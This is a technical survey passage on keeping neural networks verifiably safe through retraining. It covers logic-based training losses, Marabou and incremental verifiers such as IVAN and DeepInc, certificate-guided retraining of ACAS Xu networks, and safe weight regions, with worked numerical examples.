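Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues tested a controller for a gliding drone by applying the search to boxes of inputs like those used for ACAS Xu. The network reads six quantities, including speed, pitch and position, and shifts the drone's centre of mass. One rule required a moderate output when the drone is near its planned path and at a suitable pitch angle. After ordinary training, the rule held at 23% of random test points, and every search found a violation. After training with DL2, the rule held at 100% of random test points, and 95% of searches found no violation. However, the controller's typical error grew from about 3% to about 9% of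 the output range.

Interval bound propagation starts from the range of each input and computes the range of every neuron, layer by layer, without any search. For the toy network, an input between 0 and 1 gives a first neuron between 0 and 1 and a second neuron fixed at 0, so the output lies between 0 and 1.15. Training can then lower the upper bound, and the rule is proved once that bound reaches 1. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) explains that the bounds are sound. They are exact in this example but become loose in deeper networks, so training may have to correct violations that do not exist.

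### Rules about time

Penalties can also cover whole runs. A constraint that must "always" hold is an "and" over the steps of the run, and one that must "eventually" hold is an "or". Suppose a robot must always stay at least 1 metre from people, and over four steps its distance is 1.4, 1.1, 0.8 and 0.9 metres. The penalties are 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.1. DL2 adds them to get 0.3, while taking the maximum gives 0.2, so training corrects only the third step.

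The loading-zone rule works the same way, with a penalty for every step the robot spends in the zone before the first clearance. Training can reduce that penalty only by keeping the robot out until then.

Varnai and Dimarogonas proposed their measure for signal temporal logic, a language for rules about measured quantities over time, and other researchers have translated linear temporal logic. Computing the gradient is harder, because the robot's distance at step three depends on what it did at steps one and two. Training therefore needs a model of the robot's motion through which it can trace that effect. The penalty also covers only runs of the simulated length, but a rule containing "always" applies indefinitely.

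### From training to proof

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2025) compared DL2 with up to seven fuzzy logics on four image datasets. They used a strong search for violations and balanced the two losses automatically so that poor settings would not disadvantage any logic. In a traffic-sign test, the rule required the combined probability of related signs, such as all speed limits, to be either very high or very low. With ordinary training, the classifier satisfied this rule under attack (the search found no violation) for 64% of images. The logics raised this to between 89% and 94% and reduced accuracy by less than one point. Accuracy fell more with the digit rule. Satisfaction under attack rose from 0.02% to 81% with DL2 and 93% with a fuzzy logic, but accuracy fell from 99% to 93% and 91% respectively.

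No logic was best in every case, and Flinkow and colleagues concluded that strong gradients mattered more than most of the theoretical properties. Results also depend on the set-up. *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine-Learnt Models* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2024) reports an earlier traffic-sign experiment in which accuracy fell from 57% to between 28% and 35%.

They then checked some of the networks with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. The network had to be very small for this. They checked a simple rule, that the raw score for the correct digit must stay at 3 or more when every pixel changes by up to ε. Marabou had 30 seconds for each of 500 images, and the table shows how many of them it proved the rule for.

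| Training | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 195 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| DL2 | 495 | 384 | 183 | 73 |
| Fuzzy logic | 498 | 368 | 157 | 27 |

For the two logic-trained networks, the search found no violation on any test image at ε = 0.4, the value used in their training. Marabou proved the rule for 73 images on the DL2 network and 27 on the other. Some of the remaining cases ran out of time, but on the DL2 network Marabou found a real violation in 283 of the 356 cases it settled. A perfect score under attack was therefore badly misleading. Even a proof doesn't guarantee a correct classification, because a network that gives every digit a score above 3 satisfies the rule and may still pick the wrong digit.

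In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) try to narrow this gap with a new logic. Its values can be negative, and zero or less means true, so the search still has a slope to follow where the rule holds. "Or" becomes a smooth version of the minimum,

$$A \text{ or } B \;\;\longrightarrow\;\; -\frac{1}{p}\log\left(e^{-pA} + e^{-pB}\right),$$

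and "and" becomes the matching smooth maximum. A larger p brings both closer to the exact versions. For the earlier penalties of 0.2 and 0.6, with p = 5, the result is 0.17. The gradient is −0.88 for output 1 and −0.12 for output 2, so most of the effort goes to the easier repair and the other output still gets some.

They trained each network five times. The table gives the average percentage of test cases that Marabou proved, again with 30 seconds per case. The third column of figures uses the measure for signal temporal logic, although none of these rules involves time.

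| Rule | Ordinary | DL2 | Signal temporal logic | New logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct digit scores above a threshold | 2.0 | 24.2 | 93.4 | 93.4 |
| The correct digit scores highest | 0.0 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 46.0 |
| Clothing outscores all footwear, and the reverse | 19.0 | 31.0 | 25.8 | 87.2 |
| Exactly one of each pair of opposite die faces is visible | 6.2 | 3.2 | 10.6 | 14.7 |

(The paper's introduction gives 97.4% for the new logic on clothing.) The improvement is large on two of the rules and small on the dice. The results also vary a lot between runs. The 46% has a standard deviation of 23 points, so a developer who retrained the same network twice could get very different numbers of proofs.

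A low penalty under the new logic still does not prove that the network meets the specification. For example, if two alternatives both fail by 0.05, the smooth "or" with p = 5 gives about −0.09, which counts as true. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026), a companion theory paper, calls a logic sound if a low loss guarantees that the network meets the specification. Flinkow and colleagues prove that their logic agrees with ordinary logic in the limit of infinite p, but they give no bound for the smooth version used in training. They describe their experiments as purely demonstrative.

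### When the task outweighs the rule

Even a perfect translation and a perfect search would leave the objection that applies to elastic weight consolidation too: the gain on the task can outweigh the penalty. Suppose the new task wants an output of 1.5 and the rule allows at most 1. Training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(y - 1.5)^2 + \lambda \max(0,\, y - 1),$$

where λ is now the weight of the penalty. With λ = 0.2 it settles at 1.3, and no amount of further training will change that. The violation disappears only once λ reaches 0.5. If the penalty is squared, like the one Li and colleagues used, the violation never quite disappears. With half the squared excess and λ = 10, the output is still 1.045.

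In a real network, nobody knows the necessary weight in advance, and it can change with every new task. Automatic balancing doesn't help much because it is designed to reduce both losses, whereas a safety rule should always take priority. Researchers in the field accept this objection. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues write that loss-based methods "provide (almost) no guarantees".

A proof after training can provide the guarantee, and the penalty makes that proof more likely to succeed. At ε = 0.2, Marabou proved the rule for 384 images after training with DL2, compared with 3 after ordinary training. For a system that updates often, the penalty could prevent many candidate updates from failing verification. But this requires a verifier that can handle the network. A robot policy with billions of weights would be too large to verify, so the developer would have only the penalty and test results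 to rely on.

None of these experiments updated a network whose properties had already been proved, either. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan leave open whether a logical loss can help show that properties still hold after retraining. Other methods tie the penalty to the network's earlier proof or forbid unsafe weights.

Training can also use the verifier's results. In *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024) train a network, then use a solver to search for an input that breaks the rule. If the solver proves that none exists, they stop. Otherwise they correct the example, add it to the training data and train again.

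In their small example, a network must not give a positive output for a negative or zero input. The solver finds that an input of −3 gives 10. The nearest permitted output is 0, so the pair (−3, 0) goes into the training data. They choose the nearest permitted output to keep the correction small, hoping to disturb the rest of the network as little as possible.

They tested this on a household robot whose network rates how appropriate eight actions are in a given scene. The first rule was that mopping must be the least appropriate action when a child is within 0.6 metres. About 1.5% of the original data, which came from human ratings, contradicted this rule. The solver returned up to 50 violations per round, and each correction produced up to 20 further examples nearby. All 15 combinations of network shape and training speed ended with a proof after 16 to 65 rounds, which took between 14 minutes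 and two and a half hours. The error on test data hardly changed.

The second rule compared two scenes and required that mopping near a person never rate higher than mopping near an animal. Some networks satisfied it after two rounds, but one took 136 rounds and 14 hours, and its error more than doubled, from 0.060 to 0.161.

Zavatteri and colleagues argue that the loop will probably finish, but it could in principle go on forever. If the loop in *SMiLE* (2025) stops without a proof, it still returns a certified limit on how badly the network can break the rule.

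Zavatteri and colleagues start each round from new random weights, which creates another problem for continual learning. The final network is proven to satisfy the chosen rule but may otherwise behave differently from the old one, so a developer would have to check all the other properties again.

### Learning rules in stages

Unlike replay, a logical rule doesn't require stored examples. The developer needs only the formula and box for property 3 to keep checking it during later training, because the search can generate new inputs from the box even if the original encounters are gone.

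Most work on logic and continual learning has had other aims, mainly to help a system learn facts and rules in sequence. Logic Tensor Networks are a common starting point. They represent each object as a list of numbers and each predicate, such as "can fly", as a neural network that returns a degree of truth. Training adjusts the system to make the set of rules as true as possible. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020), which sets out the full framework, mentions continual learning only as future work.

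In *Continual Reasoning*, Kyriakopoulos and d'Avila Garcez (2023) trained such networks in three stages, adding new rules at each stage and rehearsing a random selection of the old ones. Their main example is an old puzzle: birds fly, penguins are birds, and penguins do not fly. These statements contradict each other in ordinary logic. In the second stage, the network learned that birds fly and that penguins are birds, and it inferred that penguins fly. When it learned in the third stage that they do not, its confidence that normal birds fly also dropped sharply, until rehearsal restored it.

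Staged training did better on the puzzle than learning everything at once, but the order of the rules mattered. With one ordering, a run ended with penguins classified as normal birds that could fly. In a second test, about smoking among friends, the rule that smoking causes cancer reached 97.8% truth with the best ordering, compared with 71.5% when everything was learned at once. The advantage across all nine rules was modest, with staged training doing better on five and single-stage training on three.

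Two things here would worry a safety engineer. An old rule stopped holding for part of the third stage, which does no harm in a laboratory but could in a robot that acts while it learns. The method is also designed to let new information overturn old conclusions, which is sensible for rules about birds, but nobody wants that for a safety rule such as "never advise 'clear of conflict' when an aircraft is head-on".

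### Rules satisfied through the wrong concepts

Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, studied systems in which a neural network recognises concepts and a fixed layer of logic computes the answer from them. In one of their tasks, the network reads two handwritten digits and the logic adds them. Since the logic has no trainable weights, training cannot change how it adds.

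The logic layer greatly improved accuracy in a test of nine tasks learned in sequence, each with different sums. A system that had the layer and used the best conventional replay method got 68% of all the sums right after the last task. A system that had to learn addition got 19%, even though it had labels for some of the digits and the system with the logic layer had none.

But the logic checks only the sum. Suppose the training data contain just four kinds of example: 0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10, 2 + 8 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. The following reading gets all four right:

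| Digit shown | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read as | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

A network can misread every digit in its training examples and still give correct answers that satisfy every rule. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut and prove that training on the answers alone cannot rule it out, because any reading that satisfies the rules on all the examples gets the best possible score. The mistake appears only later, for example if one such network is shown 0 + 2, which it would answer with 4.

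The experiments confirmed that networks fall into such shortcuts. Accuracy was around 10% on new combinations of familiar digits. In another test, the system had to say whether two objects had the same colour or shape. It did well on the tasks it had seen but got about 25% of new combinations right. Replaying old answers didn't help much, since the wrong concepts produce those answers too.

Shortcuts also limit what a proof can guarantee. If a delivery robot with the rule "if there is a pedestrian ahead, stop" is trained only in places where pedestrians use marked crossings, its "pedestrian" concept might actually detect the crossing. A verifier could then correctly prove that the robot stops whenever the concept is active, but the robot would still drive into somebody crossing elsewhere.

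Marconato and colleagues' remedy, COOL, uses a few examples in which people have labelled the concepts themselves. It also stores the concepts that the old network recognised in past examples and penalises later changes to them. Labelling 1% of the data, about 30 examples per task for the digits and 12 for the objects, was enough to raise accuracy on new combinations by roughly 40 and 60 percentage points respectively. The labelling takes little effort for digits, but someone first has to list the concepts that matter, and again only a penalty protects the stored concepts.

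More recent work does not settle the safety question. *LTLZinc* (2025) provides a benchmark for continual learning and reasoning about time, and *Temporal Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) extends Logic Tensor Networks to temporal rules. *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* (2025) reuses logical rules from earlier tasks. *NeSyC* (2025) lets an agent revise its rules. A language model proposes general rules from the agent's experience, a symbolic program checks them for consistency, and a failed action triggers another revision. This may be a good way to learn facts about the environment, such as which cupboard doors slide and which swing. Safety rules would again need protection from revision, or an agent could respond to a failed delivery by dropping the rule about keeping away from people.

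## Re-verifying an updated network with its earlier proof

An update usually changes a network's weights only slightly, so much of the work behind an earlier proof may still be useful. How much of it a verifier can reuse depends on how it found the proof. Most modern verifiers use a method called branch and bound, according to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026).

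### Branch and bound

The verifier calculates bounds on the network's output for all inputs that satisfy the precondition. If those bounds satisfy the postcondition, the proof is finished. If they are too loose, the verifier splits the problem in two and calculates bounds for each part. It keeps splitting until it has proved every part or found a real violation.

Take the network

$$f(x) = \max(0, -2x) + \max(0, x),$$

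which reproduces the numbers in an example from Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*. For inputs between −5 and 3, the output must stay between −2 and 12. One neuron lies between 0 and 10 and the other between 0 and 3, so their sum lies between 0 and 13. That is too loose for a proof, although the true maximum is only 10. The calculation adds the largest values of both neurons, and no input makes both of them large.

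Splitting the inputs at −1 solves the problem. The output lies between 2 and 10 for inputs from −5 to −1, and between 0 and 5 for inputs from −1 to 3. Both ranges are allowed, so the property holds.

A verifier can also split on whether a neuron is on or off. If max(0, x) is on, the other neuron is off and the output is at most 3. If it is off, the output is at most 10. Verifiers for image networks usually split this way, because images have too many pixels for splitting the inputs to be practical. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the network is linear and the limits are exact. But the 300 hidden neurons of an ACAS Xu network have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, so the verifier has to choose splits that let it stop early. It spends much of its time on splits that turn out not to help.

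### Reusing the tree of splits

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) introduced IVAN, a tool that records the splits as a tree. The root is the original problem, each split adds two branches, and the leaves are the parts where the limits were tight enough. When the network changes, IVAN starts from this tree instead of from the root.

In their toy example, a network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and four neurons that can be on or off. Its output must never fall below −14. The first calculation can only show that the output is at least −21, so the verifier starts splitting. After four splits it has proved the property, with nine bounding calls in total (one for each node of the tree). Ugare and colleagues then changed the weights and compared four ways of proving the same property again:

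| Method | Bounding calls | New splits |
|---|---|---|
| Start from scratch | 9 | 4 |
| Start from the leaves of the old tree | 5 | 0 |
| Start from scratch, but try the most useful old splits first | 5 | 2 |
| Prune the old tree, then start from its leaves | 3 | 0 |

To prune the tree, IVAN scores each split by how much it improved the lower limit in the two new parts. It uses the smaller of the two improvements, since the proof has to succeed in both parts. In the example, the first split helped little, so IVAN removes it together with one of the two subtrees below it and moves the other subtree up to the root. The three remaining leaves still cover every input.

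IVAN uses the old tree only as a guide to where to split. It recalculates the limits at every leaf with the new weights and further splits any leaf that fails. An outdated tree can slow verification, but it can't lead to a false proof, so an assurance case doesn't need to show that the update was small enough for the old proof to still hold.

For changes to the last layer alone, Ugare and colleagues also prove how large an update can be before the old splits might stop working. The same tree is enough if

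$$\lVert E \rVert \le \frac{m}{\lVert C \rVert\, \eta}.$$

Here E is the change to the last layer's weights, and its size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The margin m is the amount by which the old proof succeeded at its tightest leaf, C describes the combination of outputs that the property limits, and η is the maximum length of the last layer's input vector. If the property limits a single output, C has length 1, so a margin of 2 and an η of 40 would allow a change of size 0.05, which isn't much for a layer with hundreds of weights. Ugare and colleagues leave a similar limit for the full method to future work.

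IVAN was tested on networks whose weights were rounded to 16-bit or 8-bit integers, a common way to make a network smaller and faster. The mean speedup was 2.4 times on classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs), and 3.8 times on ACAS Xu. Hard proofs sped up the most. One took 1.7 seconds instead of 75.5 after pruning cut its tree from 345 nodes to 28. Easy proofs became slightly slower, but they took so little time that this hardly mattered.

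These savings are useful but limited. The longest ACAS Xu proof in *Reluplex* took 50 hours, and at 3.8 times the speed it would still take about 13 hours.

### When reuse fails

Reusing the earlier proof stops saving time once the network has changed too much. To find out when, Ugare and colleagues changed every weight at random by up to a fixed percentage. The table shows the average speedup, where a value below 1 means that IVAN was slower than verifying from scratch.

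| Network | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR10, convolutional | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR10, wide | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR10, deep | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

With a 10% change, reusing the old tree slowed verification on four of the five networks, because it led IVAN to split on the wrong neurons. Ugare and colleagues point out that even the 2% change is larger overall than what rounding or fine-tuning usually causes. That is reassuring, but they did not test IVAN on a network that had kept learning.

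Random weight changes may be a poor substitute for training. In *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Chi and colleagues (2023) randomly changed the weights of five ACAS Xu networks by up to 5% and checked seven properties, including property 3. None of the verification results changed. But when Pham and Sun retrained 42 such networks, five no longer satisfied property 3.

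A likely reason is that random changes partly cancel out. If 50 weights leading into a neuron each change by the same small amount in a random direction, their combined effect is typically about seven times that of one change, but it can be 50 times if training pushes them all the same way. Pham and Sun do not report how far their weights moved, so the two experiments aren't strictly comparable. Still, a developer can learn little from a speedup on random changes about how often real updates will break a property, or how well the old tree will suit them.

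### Rechecking old contradictions

Yang and colleagues built the tool DeepInc on the Reluplex method, which rules out a branch when one of its linear equations can't be satisfied. Suppose a branch requires x = y + z, where x is at least 5 and y and z are each at most 2. Then y + z is at most 4, so no input belongs to this branch. If an update changes the equation to x = 1.02y + 0.97z, the right-hand side is at most 3.98, so the contradiction remains.

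DeepInc recalculates the limits with the new weights for each branch that the old search had ruled out. If the contradiction has disappeared, it searches that branch in the ordinary way. When all the weights changed, between 86% and 89% of the old contradictions remained, with no clear decline as the size of the change rose from 0.1% to 5%.

DeepInc was faster than a fresh search in 81% of cases and halved the total time. It was about 42 times as fast on properties that the network violated, compared with 1.6 times on properties that held, because the new violation usually lay in the same branch as the old one. When the violation had moved to another branch, starting from the old branch only added time.

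Olive, a more recent tool presented in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also looks first where a violation is most likely. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains how to estimate that likelihood from a part's depth in the tree and its calculated limit. Limits tend to get tighter with every split, so a bad limit deep in the tree is more likely to mean a real violation. Olive does clearly better than other tools when the updated network violates the property, and about as well as IVAN when the property holds. A developer could therefore reject bad updates sooner, but approving good ones would take about as long as with IVAN.

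All these tools require the old and new networks to have the same structure. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) includes both the same structure and similar weights in its definition of incremental verification. An update that adds neurons, for example to recognise a new class of object, does not meet that definition.

Some results of an old search are also unsafe to carry over. Elsaleh and colleagues store "conflicts", combinations of neuron states in which no permitted input can violate the property, so that later searches can skip them. They prove this is sound when the network stays the same and the new question is narrower than the old one, but it would not be sound after an update. In the toy network above, no input switches both neurons on, so that combination is a conflict. If an update changes max(0, −2x) to max(0,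 −2x + 0.1), every input between 0 and 0.05 switches both on, and a verifier that skipped this combination could miss a violation among those inputs.

Conflicts can still save time when checking a single new version, since a verifier often runs many related queries on it. In one test on a spacecraft docking problem, they cut the average time from 84 to 44 seconds. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar method that shares parts of proofs between different inputs to one unchanged network.

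Another option is to compare the updated network directly with the original. *Revisiting Differential Verification* aims to prove that a network behaves equivalently to a validated one after pruning and retraining. This suits updates meant to change only the network's size or speed. An update that teaches the network something new must change some outputs, so the developer could require equivalence only on the old inputs.

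### Verifying while the system runs

A robot that adapts during operation can't wait hours for a proof. Wei and Liu studied a network that predicts a person's movements from their recent velocities and adapts to that person. The predicted velocities and accelerations had to stay within reasonable limits. Wei and Liu updated the weights by ordinary training over 100 time steps and checked the network after each step.

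The verifier saved time in three ways. First, it reused its earlier division of the inputs into 250 parts and only recalculated the limits for each part. Second, it calculated limits that hold for a range of weight values. For example, if the weight of −2 in the toy network may lie anywhere between −2.1 and −1.9, the output stays between 1.9 and 10.5 in one part and between 0 and 5.1 in the other. Both ranges are allowed, so an update from −2 to −2.1 needs no new calculation. Third, if only the last layer had changed, the verifier reused everything it had calculated for the earlier layers.

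Keeping the old parts reduced the average time per check from 11.6 seconds to 3.9, and adding the weight ranges reduced it to 0.43. When only the last layer changed, all three methods together reduced it to 0.12 seconds. The speedup matters because Wei and Liu require each check to finish before the robot uses the new prediction, and a person at normal walking speed covers about 16 metres in 11.6 seconds but only about 60 centimetres in 0.43.

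However, even when the verifier started afresh each time, it could prove the property for only about 94% of the input region, and the faster methods covered about 93%. Nobody knows whether the property holds for the rest. If the verifier does find a violation, the robot has to stop until someone repairs the network, and Wei and Liu leave the repair to future work.

### Certificates that guide retraining

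The tools described so far take the updated network as given. Pham and Sun also use the earlier proof during retraining, to make the new network more likely to pass verification. They call the method certified continual learning.

It starts from a certificate, a stored record of a proof that takes less work to check than to find. Here the certificate is a chain of conditions, one for each layer:

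$$\phi_l(x_l) \Rightarrow \phi_{l+1}\big(f_l(x_l)\big) \;\text{ for every layer } l, \qquad \phi_k \Rightarrow \text{post}.$$

The condition φ₀ is the precondition, x with the index l is the set of values entering layer l, and k is the number of layers. In Pham and Sun's tests, each condition gives every neuron in a layer a lower and an upper limit. If the values entering a layer are within their limits, the values leaving it must be within theirs, and the limits on the final outputs must imply the property. Anyone can check the chain one layer at a time without searching for a proof again.

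A chain of ranges loses some information, though. If two neurons always have equal values between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but their ranges only show that it lies between −1 and 1. The property may therefore still hold when the chain is broken.

Before retraining, Pham and Sun choose random inputs that satisfy the precondition and label them with the old network's outputs. They add these examples to the new training data, as in replay but without any stored data. They use only five examples for each ACAS Xu network and ten per certificate elsewhere, because artificial inputs could distort the network's other behaviour.

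During retraining, a penalty discourages neurons from leaving their certified ranges. For a neuron with value v and certified range from a to b, it is

$$\left(v - \frac{a+b}{2}\right)^2 \text{ if } v \text{ is outside the range, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The certified range for the score of "weak right" is 2.04 to 2.39, so a score of 2.3 incurs no penalty and a score of 2.5 incurs a penalty of about 0.08. The penalty applies only to inputs that satisfy the precondition. The new ACAS Xu data came from distant encounters and property 3 concerns close ones, so the penalty could apply only to the five artificial examples.

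After each pass through the data, the method checks the certificate. If the chain is broken, it tries to prove the property again with DeepPoly, a fast but incomplete verifier, and stores the new certificate if the proof succeeds. If the proof fails, it tries to repair the network by changing biases, the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums.

### One repair in detail

Pham and Sun retrained ACAS Xu networks with their method, and one needed such a repair. DeepPoly could no longer prove property 3, which forbids the advice "clear of conflict" in close head-on encounters.

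To restore the old certificate, the repair has to bring each output back into its certified range. For "clear of conflict" this range was −3.35 to 1.75, a span of 5.1. In the retrained network, the weighted sum for this output ran from −3.22 to 2.89 before adding the bias, a span of 6.1. Changing the bias shifts the range without narrowing it, so no bias could make it fit. The other four outputs had the same problem.

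But the old ranges were stricter than the property required. These networks give the advice with the highest score, so the property holds if one other output always scores higher than "clear of conflict". Pham and Sun used Craig interpolation, a technique from logic, to find out which limits they could loosen. If a statement P implies a statement Q, a Craig interpolant is a statement that follows from P, implies Q, and contains only variables that appear in both P and Q. It keeps a reason why Q is true and leaves out irrelevant details of P.

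Here P was the list of certified output ranges and Q was the property. The solver returned

$$\text{score of "weak right"} \;\ge\; \text{score of "clear of conflict"} + 0.288.$$

The number 0.288 is the gap between the lowest certified score for "weak right", 2.04, and the highest for "clear of conflict", 1.75. As long as that gap remains, it doesn't matter how high the "weak right" score rises or how low the "clear of conflict" score falls. Pham and Sun therefore raised the upper limit for "weak right" from 2.39 to 4.77 and lowered the lower limit for "clear of conflict" from −3.35 to −6.70.

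With these wider ranges, suitable biases existed. The method sets each bias to the middle of its permitted values, −2.31 for "clear of conflict" and 1.84 for "weak right". The score for "clear of conflict" then stays below 0.59 and the score for "weak right" stays above 2.54, so property 3 holds again.

The repair reduced the network's accuracy from 86.2% to 85.2%. A bias affects every encounter, including those outside the precondition, so the repair also changed some advice that property 3 doesn't cover. Someone would have to check where the new errors are. Loosening the ranges further made accuracy fall quickly, so Pham and Sun recommend widening them gradually and stopping as soon as the property holds.

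### How well the method works

The table shows how many properties the verifier could still prove after retraining, followed by the new network's accuracy. The ACAS Xu column covers 42 networks with one property each. The MNIST and CIFAR10 properties concern robustness, and the income properties concern fairness.

| Training | ACAS Xu | MNIST | CIFAR10 | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37 of 42; 89.3% | 0 of 25; 46.9% | 0 of 25; 37.0% | 10 of 10; 81.9% |
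| With artificial examples only | 41 of 42; 89.5% | 25 of 25; 75.3% | 25 of 25; 29.6% | 10 of 10; 83.5% |
| With 20% of the old data | 42 of 42; 90.8% | 23 of 25; 93.0% | 4 of 25; 46.8% | 10 of 10; 84.1% |
| Full method | 42 of 42; 89.4% | 25 of 25; 74.7% | 25 of 25; 33.0% | 10 of 10; 82.6% |
| Full method and 20% of the old data | 42 of 42; 90.7% | 25 of 25; 93.2% | 25 of 25; 39.8% | 10 of 10; 84.1% |

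The full method kept all 102 properties and added little to the training time (on CIFAR10, it took about eight minutes instead of seven and a half). Using the artificial examples alone, the step that takes the least computation, kept 101 of them. The more elaborate repair with interpolation saved only one more property, though that property could still matter to a developer.

Reusing old training data protected accuracy much better than it protected the properties. On CIFAR10, training with a fifth of the old data gave the highest accuracy but preserved only four of the 25 properties. Pham and Sun explain that ordinary training examples rarely satisfy the properties' preconditions. Adding the full method preserved the other 21 properties but lowered accuracy by seven points.

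They also retrained a digit classifier four times, starting with 0 and 1 and adding two new digits each time. The method kept all 25 robustness certificates from the first round to the last. By then, however, the network recognised 0 only 64% of the time and 1 only 78% of the time, and its accuracy on every digit from 2 to 7 was zero. It did well only on 8 and 9, the digits it had learned last.

This result shows how little the certificates covered. Each one protects a single chosen picture of a 0 or a 1 and slight variations of it, so the network could misread most other pictures without violating any certificate. The later digits had no certificates. When Pham and Sun also kept a fifth of the old data, accuracy on individual digits ranged from 74.8% to 97.9%.

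The protected regions were also very small. For CIFAR10, each pixel could change by up to 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, that is about a quarter of the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, so the certificate would cover no other 8-bit image. Property 3 is much more useful because its precondition describes a whole class of encounters.

### Using such a check before release

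When a repair fails, the method drops the certificate and continues without it. Pham and Sun prove that every certificate remaining at the end is valid, but they do not guarantee that any particular certificate will remain. A developer who relies on property 3 would therefore need a separate rule that blocks the release if the certificate for that property is missing.

The order of the certificates also matters, because the repair procedure adds them one at a time and drops any that conflict with those already accepted. Safety properties should therefore come first, or the procedure might keep a minor robustness property and drop a rule about collisions.

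Network size is another limit, as the largest network in these tests had only about 4,600 neurons. Sampling and the penalty should work on much larger networks, but they guarantee nothing on their own. Pham and Sun acknowledge that the verification step scales no better than existing verifiers. Reusing the old splits helps by a modest factor, so it won't make a robot policy with billions of weights verifiable.

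A faster, complete verifier that starts from the old tree, as IVAN does, could at least reduce the number of good updates that fail the check. It could settle many of the cases DeepPoly leaves open before anyone changes a bias. None of these studies tried the combination.

Even then, the network is checked only after it has learned. A robot might spend a night learning to handle a new type of package, and the verifier might then find that the new weights break a rule about people nearby. The developer can try a repair, which may undo part of what the robot learned, or train again with different settings and hope for a better result. If the new task and the old rule require incompatible outputs, every attempt will fail. When the certificates are beyond repair, Pham and Sun advise training a new model from scratch, which means proving every property again without an earlier proof to start from.

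## Weight regions proved safe before learning resumes

A developer can avoid a failed check at the end of training by doing the proof before training starts. The method starts with the approved network and finds a safe weight region around it, which is a set of weight settings that have all been proved to meet the specification. Any learning algorithm can then run on any data. If it produces weights outside the region, a short program moves them to a nearby point inside, a step called projection. The earlier proof covers the resulting network, so nobody has to run a verifier after the update. The maker of a medical device could also use such advance evidence to support changes it plans before approval.

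### A region for two weights

Take a network with two weights and no hidden layer,

$$y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2,$$

which must output at least 2 for the input x = (1, 2). The approved weights are 0.5 and 1, so the output is 2.5 and there is 0.5 to spare. If each weight may move by up to 1/6 in either direction, the lowest possible output is

$$\left(\tfrac12 - \tfrac16\right)\cdot 1 + \left(1 - \tfrac16\right)\cdot 2 = 2,$$

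so every pair of weights in this box is safe. Projection onto a box only requires clipping: a weight above its upper limit moves down to the limit, and a weight below its lower limit moves up. Here is what clipping does to two updates:

| Proposed weights | Output | Weights after clipping | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.6) | 1.4 | (0.33, 0.83) | 2.0 |
| (0.2, 1.05) | 2.3 | (0.33, 1.05) | 2.43 |

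Clipping repairs the unsafe update, which moved the weights to (0.2, 0.6). It also changes the harmless update, which moved them to (0.2, 1.05), and may undo part of what the network learned. The safe weights are all those on one side of the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 2, and a box around the approved weights can't cover that whole region.

Other boxes are possible. The one with the largest area lets w₁ move by 0.25 and w₂ by 0.125. A slightly smaller box lets them move by 0.3 and 0.1, and it does contain the harmless update. So the choice of box affects what the network can learn later.

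### Bounds over a range of weights

Interval bound propagation can do this calculation in a larger network. Earlier, it pushed a range of inputs through fixed weights, but here the weights have ranges too. Wei and Liu used the same idea to skip checks after small updates.

Suppose an input of 2 is multiplied by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1. The neuron's value then lies between 1.8 and 2.2. If the next weight lies between −1.1 and −0.9, the output lies between −2.42 and −1.62, the smallest and largest products of the end points. Applying max(0, x), or any other function that never decreases, to both ends of a range gives the new range.

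A classifier's worst case on one example combines the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible scores for all the others. If the correct class still has the highest score, every network in the region classifies that example correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of examples for which this is true.

The certified accuracy is usually lower than the accuracy of the worst network in the region. One reason is that in a deep network, a change in an early weight affects many later neurons, and the bounds are computed as if each of those effects could take its worst value independently. But the certified accuracy can be too low even with a single layer. Suppose wx + 0.5 must be positive for the examples x = 1 and x = −1, and w may lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The first example fails at w = −1 and the second at w = 1, so the certified accuracy is zero. But no single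 value of w fails both, so every network in the region gets at least one of the two right.

### Nested boxes

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) applies such bounds to continual learning. Its example is a car that learns to drive in snow during winter and must not forget how after learning new skills in summer. Weights that suit both seasons must lie where the two seasons' regions overlap. Finding that overlap is easy if the regions are boxes, but it is NP-hard for regions of arbitrary shape, so no known method solves large cases efficiently.

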